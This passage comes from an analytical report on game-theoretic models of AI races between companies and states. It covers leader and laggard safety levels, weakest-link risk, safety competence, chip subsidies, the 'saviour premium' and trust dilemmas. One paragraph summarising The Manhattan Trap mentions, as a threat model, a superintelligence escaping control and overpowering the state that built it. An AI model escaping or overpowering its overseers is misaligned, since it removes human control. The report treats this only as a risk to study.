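The leader's values are irrelevant only because both actors choose at the same time. Suppose instead that the leader can commit to its safety level first. (This is also an extension worked out here, with a gap of 0.2 and d = 0 for both actors.) Against a laggard with enmity 0.9, the leader can commit to a safety level of 0.22 and win, an outcome it values at 0.22. Or it can commit to complete safety and let the laggard win. The laggard will then choose a safety level of almost 0.8, since it needs to be only 0.2 less careful than the leader to win. The leader values that outcome at 0.8 × (1 − e), where e is now the leader's own enmity.

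A leader with enmity below about 0.72 prefers to lose. Losing reduces the risk from 0.78 to 0.20 but gives the prize to the more hostile actor. If the laggard is milder (enmity 0.3), the leader can win at a safety level of 0.67, and it prefers to lose only if its own enmity is below about 0.17.

If the laggard commits first, the result is even better, because the risk falls to zero. The laggard cannot win, since the leader can always lower its own safety just enough to stay ahead. But as long as the laggard's enmity is below 1, it would rather lose to a safe winner than to a dangerous one. It therefore promises a safety level of at least 0.8, which lets the leader stay ahead with complete safety. Even the laggard with enmity 0.9 benefits, with a payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

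These results depend on promises that the other side can see and believe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that commitment can help. They study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. The researchers also see merit in a cautious government project, partly because it would encourage private competitors to take more care.

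### When the most eager actor decides

In the baseline race, only the winning system can cause a disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that every competitor develops a working product and that any of these products can ruin everyone.

Economists call this a **weakest-link** problem. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) defined the term for shared benefits whose total equals the smallest contribution anyone makes. A sea wall that several landowners build in sections protects them only as well as its lowest section. In Polborn's model, the shared benefit is safety, and the least careful developer sets its level. Polborn also applies the model to criminal gangs, which use violence against each other but risk a crackdown on them all if any gang goes too far.

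Each of N actors chooses its recklessness x, for instance how much it lets an AI system do on its own. Higher x makes the product more competitive. But there is some level of x that triggers a disaster, and nobody knows where it is. F(x) is the probability that x is high enough to trigger it. An actor's payoff is

(1 − F(x_max)) × v × x^α/(sum of everyone's x^α) − F(x_max)

where x_max is the highest recklessness anyone chooses. The fraction is the actor's chance of winning, or its share of the market. The exponent α is decisiveness, which plays the same role as m in the contest that Emery-Xu and colleagues use. A disaster is worth −1, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth v, which differs from actor to actor. On the enmity scale, v corresponds to e = v/(1 + v), so an actor with v = 0.1 has an enmity of about 0.09 and an actor with v = 1 has an enmity of 0.5.

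Polborn illustrates v with the Manhattan Project, some of whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending mankind. Someone who meant that literally would have v = 0. Compton later settled on a limit of about three in a million for this risk. If the bomb meant certain victory and going without it meant certain defeat, his v was equal to that limit.

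If an actor is more careful than its most reckless competitor, its extra caution doesn't reduce the risk, which depends on x_max, but does lower its chance of winning. It therefore does better by becoming less careful until it matches that competitor. The same is true of every other actor, so in any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random) they all pick the same x, even if some want to win much more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pressure on real firms, which may lose market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for extra testing.

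Which common levels are stable? Nobody gains by moving below the common x, for the reason just given. Moving above it, to some y, must not pay either:

(1 − F(x)) × v/N − F(x) ≥ (1 − F(y)) × v × y^α/((N − 1)x^α + y^α) − F(y), for every y above x.

The actor with the highest v is always the most tempted to move to a higher level of risk, because the move adds the same risk for every actor, but this one values the extra chance of winning most. If it stays at its current level, so does everyone else. Its v alone therefore determines which levels are stable.

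Suppose α is 3 and risk rises linearly with x. Two actors with v = 0.01 can hold the risk at 0.7%. If one of them has v = 0.1 instead, the lowest stable risk is 6.7%, the same as if both had v = 0.1.

For this reason, moderate statements from some AI companies may be weak evidence of how safe the race will be. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, on whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were sure to join. "I think so," he said in January 2026, and Amodei agreed. In Polborn's model, such views would make no difference if a third company wanted to win more than either of theirs did.

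Everyone choosing maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because no actor can reduce the risk by holding back alone. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in assuming that the actors would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that it is the only equilibrium if they choose one after another.

### Why two competitors can be worse than three

A single developer in this model takes no risk, since it has nobody to beat. Polborn finds that the risk can peak at two developers.

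To see why, suppose all N actors have the same x, and one considers raising its x by 1%. Its chance of winning goes up by about α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. When α is 3, that is 0.75 points with two actors, 0.67 with three and 0.48 with five. The more rivals an actor has, the less likely a small increase in x is to be enough to beat them all. The actor must weigh this gain against the extra chance of a disaster, in which it would lose 1 plus its expected prize, v/N. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead" however many others die too, so if v is small, this loss hardly depends on N.

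Setting the gain against the cost gives a simple test. A common level of x can be stable only if

α × v × (N − 1)/N² ≤ ε(x) × (1 + v/N)

where v is the highest value anyone puts on winning, and ε(x) is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding disaster when x rises by 1%. If that chance drops from 0.600 to 0.588, for instance, ε is 2.

The table shows the lowest stable risk when the most eager actor has v = 0.1 and risk rises linearly with x.

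| Number of actors | Risk, α = 3 | Risk, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

Some of these figures are higher than those from Polborn's formula. The formula comes from the test above, which rules out only small increases in x, but with three or more actors a larger increase is sometimes worthwhile. For three actors and α = 30, the formula gives 39%. At that level, an actor that raised its x by 3% would increase its chance of winning from 33% to 55% and be slightly better off. The figures in the table, calculated here, use the full condition and assume that the technology allows such increases. The correction matters most in decisive races with many actors. With ten actors and α = 30, the formula gives only 21%. Two competitors are still the worst case in both columns, but additional ones help much less than the formula suggests.

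The result also depends on v being small. Polborn proves that the test gets easier to pass with each additional actor as long as v is at most 1 (enmity of at most 0.5). For more bitter rivals, the shrinking expected prize matters more, because it leaves each actor with less to lose. If v is 5 and α is 3, the lowest stable risk rises from 52% with two actors to 56% with three.

Polborn's next model points the other way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed rather than safety. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused.

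Gan also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, if the industry's total danger at a given research effort does not depend on that number. If instead every lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, each one may race less hard as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. By contrast, Polborn makes the unusual assumption that all the actors face a single unknown limit, so ten equally reckless developers are no more dangerous than one. If each developer had a separate chance of an accident, adding developers would increase the risk even if none became more reckless.

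### Why the models disagree about who matters

The baseline race and Polborn's model differ in who can cause a disaster and in how likely a small lead is to win. The table below separates these two effects by changing one assumption at a time. It is an extension calculated for this report, and it uses the 2013 payoffs throughout, with a capability gap of 0.2 and d = 0. "No luck" means that the highest score always wins. "Luck" means the contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues with a decisiveness (m) of 6. Where there are several equilibria, the table gives the safest.

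| Leader's enmity | Laggard's enmity | No luck | Luck, only the winner can cause a disaster | Luck, anyone can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Without luck, the laggard's values set the level of risk whether or not losers can cause a disaster, so one column covers both cases. If losers can cause one, a laggard that expects to lose is happy to be as careful as the leader. Only the chance to overtake might tempt it to be less careful, and it weighs that chance exactly as it would if losers couldn't cause a disaster. But enmity above 1 becomes dangerous, because a laggard that prefers disaster to defeat can choose a safety level of 0, which makes disaster certain.

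*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post about races like these, argues that in a contest without luck, a "cliff" in the payoffs, not the actors' indifference to one another's success, drives the race to the bottom. When two scores are almost level, a tiny cut in safety turns certain defeat into certain victory. The cut adds almost no risk and wins the whole prize, so it is nearly always worth making.

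With luck, there is no cliff, and each actor weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly more dangerous victory. If only the winner can cause a disaster, an actor's best safety level is

s = (1 − e) × (rival's safety) + 1/(m × rival's chance of winning)

or 1 if the formula gives more. The e here is the actor's own enmity, so both sides' values now matter. The laggard's still matter more. Starting from two actors with enmity 0.3, making the leader bitter raises the risk from 0.02 to 0.24, while making the laggard bitter raises it to 0.50. In that last case, the milder leader is so much more careful than its rival that it wins only 49% of the time, despite its greater capability.

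The baseline result returns gradually as luck becomes less important. At m = 50, against a laggard with enmity 0.9, the risk is 0.82 whether the leader's enmity is 0.3 or 0.9. This is slightly higher than with no luck, because the leader gives up some extra safety to avoid a close finish. Against a laggard with enmity 0.3, the risk still rises slightly with the leader's enmity, from 0.44 at 0.3 to 0.48 at 0.9. So the claim that the leader's values don't matter is a good approximation only for very decisive races.

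The formula also shows that an actor with no enmity toward a careless rival may still cut its own safety to keep that rival from winning. The forum post gives the example of a developer that doesn't care who builds AI as long as the AI is safe. By giving up precautions, the developer can steadily raise its chance of winning to one half, but its system then becomes as dangerous as its rival's. After a reader corrected the calculation, the result was that the developer should start cutting precautions if its chance of winning is below 25%, however careless the rival is. If the rival is much more careful than the developer, the developer should move resources into safety instead.

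When luck matters and anyone can cause a disaster, the more hostile actor sets the level of risk, as in Polborn's model. If a bitter leader faces a mild laggard, the risk of 0.18 is entirely due to the leader, and making the laggard even milder would not lower it. When both are equally hostile, the laggard sets the risk, because it is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a disaster. That is why the last two rows of this column are the same.

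In Polborn's model, the most eager actor sets the level of risk however much luck affects the outcome, provided that recklessness improves an actor's chances at least a little. Decisiveness (α) changes only how much risk that actor will accept, which for two actors with v = 0.1 is 6.7% at α = 3 and 42% at α = 30. If α is high enough, nobody shows any restraint, however little they care about winning. The finding that everyone is equally reckless is more fragile because it assumes that recklessness costs nothing in itself. If pushing the technology further takes expensive investment, Polborn expects actors that care much less about winning to stay behind the others. The most eager actor would still set the risk, but a high enough cost could stop it from going to the limit.

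*Racing to Ruin* studies a similar problem over time. Two identical firms advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced one has gone. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would want to stop even if it expected its rival to advance no further. In one example, this ceiling is 1.0 when the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, 3.5 when market shares respond moderately to a lead, and 4.7 when they respond twice as strongly. If the firms had different values, by the same argument the ceiling would be where the more eager firm wants to stop, since the other would already want to stop by then.

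## Is the race safer when the more careful actor is also the stronger?

The laggard's attitude sets the level of risk in the public-information race, so the more careful developer would do more good behind than ahead, although most people would want it to lead.

The table shows the four ways of pairing high or low caution with high or low capability. The first two results columns use the previous section's races with and without luck, where only the winner can cause a disaster. Both actors now have an enmity of 0.9, but a careful one has a disaster loss of 2, so it behaves as if its enmity were 0.3. The last column extends Roussel and colleagues' pause-or-race model, with the same settings as before and a gap of 0.2. In a disaster, a careful state loses 2 and a reckless state loses 1.

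| Leader | Laggard | Risk, no luck | Risk, luck | Risk, pause or race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Reckless | Reckless | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The race is safer when the more careful actor is the weaker one, whether or not luck plays a part, and a longer lead doesn't reverse this. At a gap of 0.8, the risk with luck is 0.23 if the careful actor leads and under 0.01 if it trails.

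In the last column, the laggard races whether the leader is careful or reckless, so the result depends on the leader's caution. A careful leader pauses alone and accepts a 62% chance of winning, while a reckless one races. The laggard would have to be much more careful to change this result. If it would lose 4 in a disaster, it would keep to a joint pause, and even the reckless leader would join if each trusted the other to stop.

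A careful leader makes the race safer when it can stay competitive while taking precautions that a reckless leader would skip. This never happens in the 2013 race model without luck.

### Caring about safety and being good at it

The table assumes that both actors get the same protection from the same precaution, which may not be true of real developers. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In a reply quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Evan Hubinger defended Anthropic's caution but not its safety competence. He believed that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making it pursue the goals its developers intend.

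To separate the two, suppose that a system is safe with probability hs. Here s is still the precaution an actor chooses and the speed it gives up, and h is its safety competence. (This is an extension worked here.) The leader has competence h₁ and the laggard h₂. If the leader chooses s, the laggard can win by choosing just under s − Δ, which is worth h₂(s − Δ) to it. If it holds back instead, it gets (1 − e)h₁s. The two are equal when

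s = Δ/(1 − (1 − e)h₁/h₂)

and this is the most precaution the leader can take without losing. If the bottom of the fraction is no larger than Δ, the leader can choose complete precaution.

The next table uses a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 for both actors. The last column adds luck, with m = 6, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

| Leader's competence | Laggard's competence | Leader's precaution, no luck | Risk, no luck | Risk, luck |
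|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

If the leader is half as good at safety, each precaution it takes achieves half as much. It must also take fewer precautions, because the laggard is less willing to lose to a dangerous winner. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its level of precaution from 0.40 to 0.27.

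When the laggard is half as good at safety as the leader, the risk disappears. To beat a leader that takes every precaution, the laggard would have to lower its own precaution to just under 0.8, and its system would be only 40% safe. Winning would then be worth 0.4 to the laggard, less than the 0.5 it gets from losing to a perfectly safe leader. Without luck, the risk is zero whenever the laggard has at most 62.5% of the leader's competence, provided it knows how incompetent it is.

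Teaching safety techniques to the laggard can therefore increase the risk. Raising its competence from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 0 to 0.60 if the leader is good at safety, and from 0.80 to 0.87 if the leader is bad at it. The laggard never wins, but better safety skills make winning more attractive to it, and the leader responds by speeding up. When luck also affects who wins, the laggard sometimes wins, and its skills then protect everyone. Teaching it still raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.28 if the leader is competent, but lowers it from 0.64 to 0.42 if the leader is incompetent.

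Stafford and colleagues' model supports the opposite advice. In one example, giving the laggard the leader's safety skills cut the risk from 41% to 7%. The laggard had an enmity of 0.9, so the prospect of causing a disaster did little to deter it. High enmity has a similar effect here. If both actors have an enmity of 0.9, halving the laggard's competence lowers the risk without luck only from 0.78 to 0.75.

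A leader that is bad at safety may also prefer to let the laggard win. Suppose the leader has half the laggard's competence and takes every precaution. The laggard then wins with a precaution of almost 0.8, and its system is about 80% safe. The leader values this at 0.8 × (1 − e), where e is its own enmity. It could win by being very slightly less careful, but its system would be only 50% safe. So if its enmity is below 0.375, it lets the laggard win, and the risk is 0.20 instead of 0.87. With equal competence, the leader would have had to commit in advance to letting the laggard win, but here it needs no commitment because it has no incentive to change its mind.

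At an enmity of 0.5, the leader would get 0.40 from letting the laggard win at 80% safety, compared with 0.13 from winning the race. But once the laggard has chosen 80% safety, the leader would do even better by winning at 50% safety, so it re-enters and the race lowers both actors' safety. A binding promise to stay out would help any leader with an enmity below about 0.83.

### A safe system in the wrong hands

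The risk figures so far leave out what the winner does with a safe system. Judging which winner would be best also means deciding how bad it would be, compared with a disaster, if the winner used the system to rule everyone else.

Let w be the badness of such a misuse, on a scale where a disaster is 1. A winner whose system has a risk r of disaster, and who would misuse a safe system with probability u, then causes an expected loss of

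r + (1 − r)uw.

Here are three invented developers.

| Winner | Risk of disaster | Chance of misuse if safe | Loss, w = 0.2 | Loss, w = 0.5 | Loss, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind but clumsy | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Middling | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Skilled but ruthless | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Each developer is the best winner at one of the three weights. Two people who agree about every developer's skill and intentions can therefore still disagree about who should win, if one fears extinction most and the other fears tyranny most.

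If the ruthless developer is going to win, teaching it safety still lowers the loss, even though more of its wins then end in misuse. This fails only if uw is greater than 1, which requires misuse to be both likely and worse than a disaster, as someone might think a permanent tyranny would be.

The weight w also matters when the leader stands aside. Suppose the more competent laggard is certain to misuse a safe system, while the leader never would. The loss is 0.87 if the leader wins and 0.20 + 0.80w if it stands aside. An outsider should want the leader to stand aside as long as w is below about 0.83, which is also the threshold for the leader's enmity. The thresholds match because enmity is the leader's estimate of how bad the rival's safe win would be. An outsider needn't share that estimate, particularly if part of the leader's enmity is about money.

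### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, but raises that risk if the number is above it. A natural explanation is that firms invest in making AGI safe only if it is worth having. When there are few firms, AGI has a positive expected value and extra resources can go toward making it safer. When there are many, each firm is mainly trying to develop AGI before another firm does.

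A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, told UChicago Harris that the answer may be to limit the number of competitors and then support the ones that remain. According to the online essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, merging western projects would probably reduce racing among them, but the effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States might speed up or slow down, and China might respond by speeding up.

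Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can help in some conditions, although it adds another competitor. Another extension of the contest with luck, worked out for this report, suggests that one of those conditions is that the project is more capable than its rivals. In this example, two equally capable labs have an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 6, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Each lab chooses a safety level of 0.67, so the risk is 0.33. A third lab like them raises the risk to 0.50. If the third competitor is instead an equally capable public project that always chooses complete safety, the risk is 0.31, only slightly lower than with two labs, because the project wins just 6% of the time. If the project is more capable than the labs by 0.5, it wins 58% of the time and the risk falls to 0.14.

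A careful public entrant therefore needs to be strong as well. In this example, the private labs are exactly as careful as they were without it. A safe rival makes losing less bad for them, but an additional rival also gives them more to gain from speed, and the two effects happen to cancel. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, because the private firms in their model can become more careful.

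Their model also explains why a company might race and ask for regulation at the same time. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports on one such company. If a rule binds every firm, none has to choose between safety and keeping up, so a firm can support the rule out of self-interest.

Besides speed, a lab can give up some of its service to customers for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this trade-off, in which customers' use of AI takes up computing power that could go to safety research. In the paper's illustrative baseline, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51% without delaying any capability milestone. Under the same limits on lost services and delay, the best rule tested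 that also slows capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

If this is right, a careful lab can make its work a good deal safer without falling behind technically by taking computing power from customers, though 51% is still a terrible risk. The lab would also lose some revenue, which may matter in a longer race because labs need money for chips.

### Which developer should get cheaper computing power?

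A government that wants the careful or competent developer to win could make its computing power cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how this would affect safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, according to

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

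where safety is the odds, rather than the probability, that the developer's system causes no disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. A is safety competence, and B is capability measured as productivity. The last parameter, θ, is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more powerful.

If a developer doubles both kinds of computing power, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, this is 1.19 for θ = 0.5 and 0.71 for θ = 2. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes everyone safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if it is above. Whether cheaper computing power helps or harms safety depends here on the technology, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues trace the change in sign to the number of firms. A government would want to know about both the technology and the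 number of firms before it taxed or subsidised chips.

A large enough subsidy to one developer always reduces the risk in this model, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can stop worrying about performance and spend on safety. But a small subsidy may increase the risk, for instance by giving a developer just enough to compete harder. The result for large subsidies assumes that developers care about performance only as a way to win. If a developer wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake, it will spend some of the subsidy on speed even after its rivals have given up.

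Jensen and colleagues then ask whom to help when one developer is twice as productive as the other and the government can halve the price for one of them. If θ is high, meaning that powerful systems are much harder to make safe, helping the more productive developer is better than helping its competitor, because the stronger developer pulls further ahead and faces less pressure. If θ is higher still, it is best to help neither. When θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, the less productive one should get the subsidy, because falling far behind would push it to cut corners.

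Whether to help the more careful developer depends on what makes it careful. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers with the same true A, one of which thinks safety is easier to achieve than it is. If that developer is deluded enough, and only the winner can cause a disaster, the government should subsidise the realistic one. If the gap between their beliefs is moderate, helping the realistic developer can be the worse choice. When any developer can cause a disaster, even a very large gap doesn't guarantee that helping the realistic developer is better.

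Jensen and colleagues also model a developer that is careful because it would lose twice as much in a disaster. In this case, subsidising its less careful competitor is often better, because the careful developer won't compromise much on safety anyway, while the competitor cuts safety more readily under pressure. Similarly, in the race with luck at the start of this section, extra caution did more good in the laggard than in the leader. Jensen and colleagues solved their model by computer at a range of parameter values and kept the claims that held at all of them, so their results are not proved.

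### The argument for racing

A developer that considers itself careful might instead conclude that it should race. The usual reasoning, as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarises it, is that if we don't build AGI, they will, and that would be worse. "They" may mean another company, but often means China.

The argument for racing assumes that someone will build AGI anyway, that the rival's victory would be worse than one's own, and that racing won't make everyone so much more dangerous that it cancels out the benefit of winning. Debate usually centers on the second assumption, but if the third is false, the argument fails even if the rival is much worse.

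Suppose a careless developer with no competitor would build AGI with a 40% risk of disaster. If a careful developer races against it, both cut corners, and the risk becomes 20% if the careful one wins and 60% if the careless one does. The careful developer's risk is a third of its rival's, but by racing it reduces the overall risk only if it has a better than even chance of winning. At a 30% chance, it raises the risk from 40% to 48%. The effect of racing should therefore be measured against the 40% risk the rival would pose without a race, not the 60% risk it poses if it wins one.

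*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about states, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and sacrifices some safety for speed. It rejects the assumption that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and encourage secrecy about the dangers.

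Those who favour racing can answer that holding back alone wouldn't achieve much, and Gan's model of three labs supports them. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. But a third option is a common rule on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, which in the same model reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. A careful developer that races may lose its chance of getting such a rule, especially if its racing convinces the others that no rule is possible.

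### The Saviour's Trap

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan shows how a belief in one's own carefulness can speed up deployment. Two identical actors each decide whether to deploy AGI first. AGI is worth V, deploying it costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. A disaster costs each actor D, and the winner takes everything. Going first is worth

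πV − (1 − π)D − I

and going second is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels, and an actor prefers to go first as soon as V is above I/π. However terrible the disaster would be, it has no effect on this threshold.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 20. Each actor will then rush to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". For example, if AGI is worth 2, the expected payoff is −3.4 for going first and −4 for going second, so both actors rush to deploy even though each expects a loss.

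Now let one actor believe that its rival's system would be less safe than its own. Deploying first then has an additional benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (π_self − π_rival).

If the actor thinks it is safer by two percentage points (0.80 against 0.78), the premium is 0.4, and its threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If it thinks it is safer by five points, the threshold is zero, and it would deploy first even if AGI were worth next to nothing. Doubling the size of the disaster, D, to 40 lowers the threshold further, from 0.75 to 0.25 for an actor with a two-point advantage. Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot", a limited accident that shows how dangerous AI is, could speed up the race, since those who fear disaster most would feel the greatest need to deploy before somebody less careful does.

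Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as people who justify going faster by their superior safety. But Altman's argument, as Tan reports it, was that AGI led by the United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives, which is about goals rather than safety competence. A developer can also consider itself the safest and still prefer that everyone slow down. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and both Altman and Musk voiced support.

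Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to get 44% of the prize for an actor to wait as long as is best for both. Tan calculated that figure for actors that consider themselves equally safe. Sharing the prize doesn't work on a would-be saviour. An actor that thinks it is five points safer than its rival would still deploy first if the prize were split equally, because it isn't racing for the prize. The second remedy is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. This still works on a would-be saviour, because it makes deploying an unsafe system costly whatever the developer's motive. Tan admits that the ideal deposit, twice one actor's loss from a disaster, would be too large for anyone to pay.

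The best reply to Tan is that the actor may be right to believe its rival is less safe. If a rival is about to deploy a system that is 78% safe and nobody can stop it, deploying one that is 80% safe first lowers the risk of disaster from 22% to 20%. The saviour premium is the value of preventing some disasters, and an actor that ignored it would be making a mistake. Tan's formula shows that the belief makes the actor deploy sooner, not that the belief is wrong.

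Being right about the rival isn't enough to justify deploying now, however, if the rival would have waited. Tan compares deploying now only with letting the rival deploy now. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause at any time, and each can count to some extent on the other's wish to avoid a disaster, so high risk rules out perpetual racing.

In Tan's formula, the probability that a system is safe is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast the developer learns. Safety therefore depends only on the product of the two, and a developer that learns twice as fast as its rival is no safer if it deploys in half the time. Tan gives every developer the same λ, so the comparison here extends the formula to different rates. At a learning rate of 0.1 a month, a system has a 70% chance of being safe after 12 months. A rival that learns at half that rate reaches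 only 45% in 12 months, but 70% in 24. If the rival would have deployed at 12 months, the world is better off with the faster learner's system. But if the rival would have taken 24 months and the faster learner deploys after 8 to be sure of winning, its system has only a 55% chance of being safe, and the world would have been better off with the slower learner.

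## Can actors with different values still cooperate?

An actor that thinks its rival is careless may still prefer that both slow down. But it may also be tempted to keep going while the rival slows down. Researchers disagree about how strong this temptation is, even when the actors have identical values.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. In a **trust dilemma**, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, so it is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, as in the Trust world described earlier. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma need some way to punish cheating, whereas those in a trust dilemma mainly need to reassure each other.

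*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when each description fits. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated strategy. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

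Accelerating against a country that keeps to the baseline raises the chance of coming first by 0.5 − x. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma if c is larger. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so that the left side equals 2. Joint restraint is worth 6 to each country. If c is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone, and restraint breaks down. If c is 3, it gets only 5, and restraint can hold. A joint race is an equilibrium at any c, because once one country accelerates, both pay the full cost anyway and the other loses nothing by joining in.

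Expecting AGI soon makes restraint harder. Abraham and colleagues also model AGI as arriving at random over many rounds, while both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 1 and each country must pick one strategy for good. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint holds as long as a country earns at least 0.11 more per round under the baseline than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the country must earn at least 1 more per round.

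Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the racers' own premises to argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reason that racing makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But if superintelligence is that powerful, rivals might go to war to stop the project, a system that escaped control could overpower the state that built it, and the few people in charge of it could seize power at home. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

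With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will. Another of their examples requires far more trust. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds, even though it thinks China would probably have held back. So two states can be in a trust dilemma and still each need to be over 90% sure that the other will hold back. Even *Against racing to AGI* grants that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race.

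A simpler argument concerns an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence at all. Let an actor value winning at W, disaster at −D and the world as it is at 0, and let p be the risk that its system causes a disaster. Breaking a joint pause pays only if (1 − p)W is more than pD, that is, if

p < W/(W + D).

The limit is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The value of losing to the rival doesn't affect the limit, because nobody loses during a pause. It matters in the RAND model because some country always builds AGI there, and restraint only affects how it is built.

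Even bitter rivals may therefore be able to keep a pause. Suppose an actor values winning at 1, a rival's safe win at −1 and disaster at −9. By the formula for enmity given earlier, its enmity is 0.2, so it would run a 15% risk of disaster to stop a perfectly safe rival from winning. But it would not run that risk to break a pause, where its limit is 10%. (This example is an extension worked here.)

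### When only one side wants to stop

Names like "prisoner's dilemma" suggest that both sides face the same choice. The games in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks, all look the same to both players, which cuts the number of possible two-by-two games from 144 to 12. Abraham and colleagues also give both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the risks, and leave differences in either to later work. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about how bad a disaster would be to later work too.

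The RAND model extends easily to two countries that differ. The numbers above stay the same, except that the first country puts the cost of accelerated development at 1 and the second puts it at 3. Each cell lists the first country's payoff first.

| | Second holds back | Second accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 5 |
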